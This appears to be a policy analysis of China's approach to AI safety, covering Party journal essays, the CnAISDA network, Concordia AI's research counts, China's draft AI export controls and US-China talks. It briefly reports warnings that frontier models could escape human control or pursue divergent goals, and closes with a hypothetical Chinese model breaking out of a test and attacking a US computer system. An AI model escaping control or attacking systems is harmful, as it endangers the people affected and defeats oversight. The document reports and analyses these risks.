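Both arguments appeared together in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published in Chinese on 16 November, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans intended and could even threaten human survival. The essay lists this last among cross-border dangers, after forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that escalate a conflict by mistake. It concludes that no country can cope with these dangers alone. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global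 AI Governance Face?*, a shorter piece that includes the essay's description of the dangers but not its proposed remedies.

To support the fairness argument, Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital, but does not say where China, which has many large models, fits in. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting mistrust has held up work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

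The remedies are much milder than the warning. Since full agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. This is sensible diplomacy, but success in all three would not help keep a frontier model under control. To address that problem, the essay repeats the measures in Xi's July speech and adds unspecified safety "red lines".

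National sovereignty can also conflict with shared safety. Qing Yuan wants every state to choose the form of regulation that suits it, with no single template. But if an AI system that escapes in one country endangers all the others, everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest rules. Common red lines could solve this, but only if governments agreed on where to draw them and how to check compliance.

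### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Since November 2023, several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that research the risks of advanced AI. The first were in Britain and the United States, and they test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user mount a cyberattack. Ten founding members, including Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China, which had no institute at the time, was not among them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that observers were unsure whether the organisers had excluded China or Chinese officials had moved too slowly.

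The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) filled that gap. Its founders presented it on 11 February 2025 in Paris, at a side event of the French government's AI Action Summit. It is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
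- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under that ministry

CnAISDA's website describes its job as representing China in talks and joint work with similar research bodies abroad, according to DigiChina. Singer and colleagues accept this description. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name. Several members test models independently, including for whether the models would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but CnAISDA itself has no evident power to test a Chinese company's model or delay its release.

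The association's status at home is just as vague. Fu Ying wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not name the ministry. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and that setting it up as a network spared officials from choosing one institution over its rivals. They still regard it as a victory for the scholars who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. That seems fair, though those scholars mostly gained a platform.

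CnAISDA's founding text goes further than the government's three main documents. It proposes that the UN be the central forum, that safety institutes share what they learn, and that scientists and governments agree on "risks and red lines". The English version would also "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version only calls for early warning of such systems, which is much weaker because a threshold commits people to a number in advance. Both versions call for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is the clearest case of Chinese experts asking for some AI to be guarded, and it is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open source, because nobody can stop the spread of weights that are already public.

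Rivalry with the United States hinders cooperation even on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. This may discourage American researchers from working with it. Other countries have been more willing to cooperate. Singapore has worked with the academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations.

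CnAISDA's most concrete product is a set of company safety commitments that it took over from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. The alliance first released them in December 2024, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued them under its own name at WAIC in July 2025, with slightly more about international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then the best-known Chinese developer abroad, was missing from the second round, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out. CnAISDA also hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

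CnAISDA has been much less visible in 2026 than its members. Zhou's expert group and the frontier-risk report that Zeng is leading belong to other organisations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that the new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. This may be happening, but an intergovernmental body concerned mostly with training and standards is a poor substitute for a group of scientists that foreign safety institutes can contact.

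### What Concordia AI has counted

Much of what foreigners know about this community comes from Concordia AI. Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. Concordia also participates in the community it reports on. It recommends closer cooperation with China, runs a safety forum at WAIC, and worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a plan for managing frontier risks. Its reports are still useful because it publishes its criteria and includes findings unfavorable to China.

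Concordia AI published the first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave it to other guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month. For the second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia collected papers on frontier model safety to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It counted a research group as "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, usually the supervisors, on at least three such papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 under the looser 2023 standard. Output rose from about six papers a month to nearly 15.

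The 2024 edition found "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Its evidence was that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the British summit's statement on frontier risks, in November 2023. China had also co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution in March 2024, issued a joint statement with France that May, and agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States.

Concordia also counted unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. It found eight since 2022, all either Track 1.5, which mix officials and outside experts, or Track 2, which involve experts alone. Only two dealt mainly with frontier safety. China and the United States alone had at least 40 Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on all subjects. Most participants in the AI dialogues were specialists in foreign policy or defence, and few were scientists. One exception was the International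 Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Bengio helped to convene. Its first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, ended in joint declarations on dangers including the loss of human control.

The same report shows how much China's message depended on its audience. China's April 2024 statement with African countries focused on research, infrastructure and technology transfer, and mentioned safety only briefly. Concordia found that top leaders at home were promoting both faster development and stronger security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". China's first national standard for generative AI security mentioned deception and self-replication by AI systems but contained no concrete measures against them.

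Concordia published further editions in 2025 and on 14 July 2026. Its *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC called the Action Plan's safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear. Concordia's count of frontier safety papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The increase in papers has not obviously made the models safer. Concordia AI also tests frontier models itself. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

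### How much the promises are worth

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that Western specialists were reading too much into statements like these. He criticized Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". He did not mention Concordia, but his objection applies equally to its talk of convergence. It also applies to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence. The paper cites the Bletchley Declaration, the Action Plan and CnAISDA's own website.

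Colville's case rests on what Chinese regulators mean by "safety". The Chinese word, *anquan*, also means "security". Standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 commitments had helped write these standards. Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added official ones.

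This is good evidence that Chinese developers build political censorship into what they call safety, but weaker evidence that they ignore catastrophic risk, since a company can test for both. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and researchers at Tianjin University test models for power-seeking. The Carnegie scholars and Concordia also recognize the role of censorship, and both describe control of content as the main concern of China's AI rules.

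Colville's argument about the promises themselves is better supported. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the developers' commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which require each signatory to set out risk thresholds and what it will do on reaching them. None of the three had done what it promised by the time of the *AI Frontiers* article, though the article adds that compliance was inconsistent elsewhere too.

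The research firm SemiAnalysis later looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes models released before any of the commitments, and companies may run tests without publishing the results. Still, Chinese companies have so far published very few of the test results that Zhou Bowen wants other countries to recognise.

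## Whether China practises the openness it asks for

Chinese companies publish few safety tests but many models. On 18 September 2026 Zhang Li, an assistant minister of commerce, announced that worldwide downloads of Chinese AI models had passed 10 billion, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Automated systems download the same model many times, so the number of users must be far smaller. The free models include some of China's best. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Science and Technology Daily called it the largest open-source model in the world at the time.

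The government's own conduct is more mixed. In October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI technology, and its talks with the United States have so far produced few binding commitments from either side.

### Why companies give their models away

Most Chinese developers came late to foreign markets, with unfamiliar names and fewer good chips than their American rivals. Offering a model for free attracts users quickly, and the developer can then sell them hosting and support. Foreign businesses that would hesitate to send their data to China can also download the model and run it on their own machines. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a different reason for openness in a 2024 interview. He said that secrecy brings only a short-lived advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that publishing helps a company attract talent.

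Open weights also suit a country short of chips, because whoever downloads a model supplies the computing power to run it. Every foreign developer who builds on a Chinese model helps make its formats and tools standard, creating the dependence that Kendra Schaefer worries about. The government also gets a diplomatic benefit at almost no cost. Zhang Li listed the downloads with solar panels and wind turbines among the things China supplies to the world.

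These motives are mostly self-interested. A hospital in Kenya can still use the model, but the motives make the openness conditional. A company with a clear lead could earn more by charging for access, as Baidu does with its closed model ERNIE 5.0, and a government that sees the best models as strategic assets may want to keep them at home. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In a podcast that month, Trivium China described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks and its own ability to control them.

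### The draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026), 23 of the 40 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing. The others concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

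They would ban 14 of the technologies and require a licence for 26. The bans would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, as well as large models trained on "core data", a legal category for data that bears most directly on national security. High-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would also be banned. Technologies requiring a licence would include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

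The licensing rule likely to affect the most companies applies to the core technology of large models. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

A model can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used for each token, or word fragment, times the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. If a model with 2.8 trillion parameters used 100 billion for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens, it would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, but it would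 still need a licence because of its size.

The ranking is harder to apply because a place in the top ten depends on the test and can change within weeks, although the commerce ministry says that most of the listed technologies have clear technical indicators. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Because DeepSeek has already published the full weights, the draft would not restrict them.

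The thresholds for other technologies are just as specific. Rong reports that agent technology would need a licence if it can coordinate 60 agents at once or choose among 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. Chip design technology would need one if it uses manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or less, among other criteria. The rules on clusters apply to those with at least 10,000 accelerator chips.

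One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before transferring any listed technology abroad. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and it covers deals already under way. The company must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

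The rule on foreign control fits the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August Manus said it would remain independent. Rong thinks the case was a major reason for the new controls.

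### One new model, three ways to sell it abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, without using core or important data. It could offer the model to foreigners through an online service, publish the weights, or license the model privately to a foreign company.

| Route abroad | Under the draft catalogue | Under the registration rule |
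|---|---|---|
| Online service run from China | No export licence | No registration |
| Open weights | Automatic licence for the release, no control afterwards | Registration before the release |
| Licence to a foreign company to run the model itself | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse | Registration before the transfer |

The online service is the simplest case because the model stays on the company's servers. In published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry excludes from its definition of an export both access through apps, websites and programming interfaces and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing the full model on a server abroad would count as an export, though the licence could be automatic if the server belonged to the Chinese company's own cloud business.

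The draft exempts technology that is already public, but a new model's weights are not public until its developer releases them, so the release itself needs a licence. The ministry promises to grant this automatically, almost as soon as the company reports the export. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that the rules do not affect past releases and that future ones get an automatic licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and since published models and licensed them abroad, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天).

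Officials would scrutinise a private licence to one named customer most closely, but would automatically approve releasing the same model to everyone, including that customer. This arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep a dangerous model from a hostile buyer, who could simply wait for the public release. It discourages companies from selling unpublished technology to a foreign competitor while leaving them free to build a worldwide following.

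The security case is also weakest for the automatic licence. Officials cannot use a truly automatic licence to stop the release of a model that is very good at writing malicious code. If they can stop such a release, approval depends on their judgement, and Chinese open-source releases are less certain than they look. The ministry could reasonably keep the power to refuse a licence in extreme cases, but it would then need to explain what counts as extreme.

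### A contradiction or a precaution?

In 2023 China called for AI to be shared under open-source terms and objected to technological barriers, so the draft invited the complaint that China does not practise the openness it asks for. Yuyuan Tantian admits that investors and foreign policy researchers were asking whether China was about to stop AI exports.

The ministry answers that the controls are routine and narrow. It says that it has revised the catalogue many times since 2001, that the changes target no particular country, and that the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export. It justifies restricting the rest by citing the danger that terrorists or other "non-state actors" could turn AI against critical infrastructure, and the need to keep AI under human control. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the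 rules generally do not cover products made with the listed technologies.

For someone who only wants to use Chinese AI, this answer is mostly convincing. Online services continue as before, old models stay free and new ones can still appear. The July discussions about limiting foreign access could have led to much harsher restrictions.

Countries that want to build their own AI have more reason to complain, because the draft leaves products and services unrestricted but restricts much of the knowledge needed to make them, including chip designs and the software that runs large clusters. Rong says a Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete 10,000-chip computing centre to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code that manages it. If the Chinese company built, owned and ran the centre itself, the licence would be automatic. A foreign government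 would find it easier to host Chinese infrastructure than to acquire its own, though China has promised technology transfer in its texts since 2024.

China seems to have economic motives for the controls as well as security ones. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue also protects China's economic and technological interests and keeps its best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. The previous revision, in July 2025, added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. In the introduction to its English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.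 The ministry justifies the new solar controls on security grounds, citing uses in space and defence, but China also dominates the solar industry.

The draft therefore contradicts the 2023 Initiative in principle more than it restricts foreigners in practice. China can still argue that American controls are too broad, but it can no longer easily argue that withholding advanced AI technology on security grounds is wrong, because it now proposes to do that itself and cites "international practice" in its defence.

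### How the Chinese and American controls compare

Some of the details closely resemble American controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, also set its threshold for controlling model weights at 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights. China's 14-nanometre threshold for chip design is close to the 16-nanometre threshold the United States set for Chinese chip factories in 2022.

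The biggest difference is that Washington restricts the chips themselves, while China's draft would let Huawei keep selling finished AI chips abroad and would require a licence only for transferring the designs. The American controls do considerably more harm to the country they target, because they stop China from buying chips it could use to train models.

China's approach to online access is also looser than that of the United States. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to certain advanced AI models and treated giving someone access to one as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, called both steps novel. The controls seem to have been short-lived. On 6 July, a Shenzhen trade bulletin reported that the department had withdrawn its control order on Anthropic's core models.

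Yuyuan Tantian also claims that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China applies the same technical standards to all. The claim about Washington is fair, since the Diffusion Rule did sort destinations by how far Washington trusted them. But the same article says that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will get easier terms for technology exports connected with capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Indonesia, which signed the agreement, could therefore expect better treatment than Thailand, which did not. Any state may join, so this is milder than an American blacklist, but it still favours countries in a Chinese-led group. The easier terms also give governments a practical reason to join, which WAICO's published aims did not.

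### The talks with Washington

Rong calls the control list both a bargaining chip for China in international negotiations on AI governance and a statement of its limits. The ministry described the revision as routine, but in the same set of answers it called for dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI and the loss of control over it. The United States is the most important country for such a dialogue.

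American and Chinese government officials first met specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to each side's summary, the Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and asked for the UN to be the main channel for governance. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

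Biden and Xi did reach one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The agreement probably required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to give a machine that decision, and the statement provided no way to check compliance.

Progress resumed under President Trump. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, and in September they set it up, along with a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced systems, AsiaOne reported. After discussing AI again with Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also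 agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the meeting included this, which makes it a much weaker commitment than the one from Lima.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI in good faith. Events in 2024 give this view some support. In Geneva, Chinese officials used a meeting about AI risks to complain about trade restrictions. Two months later, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing suspends safety talks over unrelated disputes, Washington cannot count on them in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

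China can complain about chip controls and still negotiate in good faith. The controls affect its AI industry more than any other American policy does, and the American delegation also brought complaints. A government negotiates in bad faith when it makes promises it does not mean to keep, and China has promised the United States so little on AI that its reliability is hard to judge. The Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul have failed to carry them out, which is a bad sign, though the state did not make those commitments.

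Chinese experts tend to blame Washington for the lack of progress, as Qing Yuan did in *Qiushi*. Fu Ying's proposal to handle catastrophic risks separately from the rest of the rivalry is more useful, and it would require concessions from both sides. The United States would have to share some safety research with a country it is trying to keep behind in AI, and China would have to keep talking even when new chip controls or an arms sale to Taiwan angered it.

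How each government uses the incident channel should be better evidence of its good faith than its speeches. If a Chinese model broke out of a test and attacked a computer system in the United States, Beijing would have to decide whether to warn Washington before American investigators traced the attack. Washington would face the same choice if an American model attacked a system in China.
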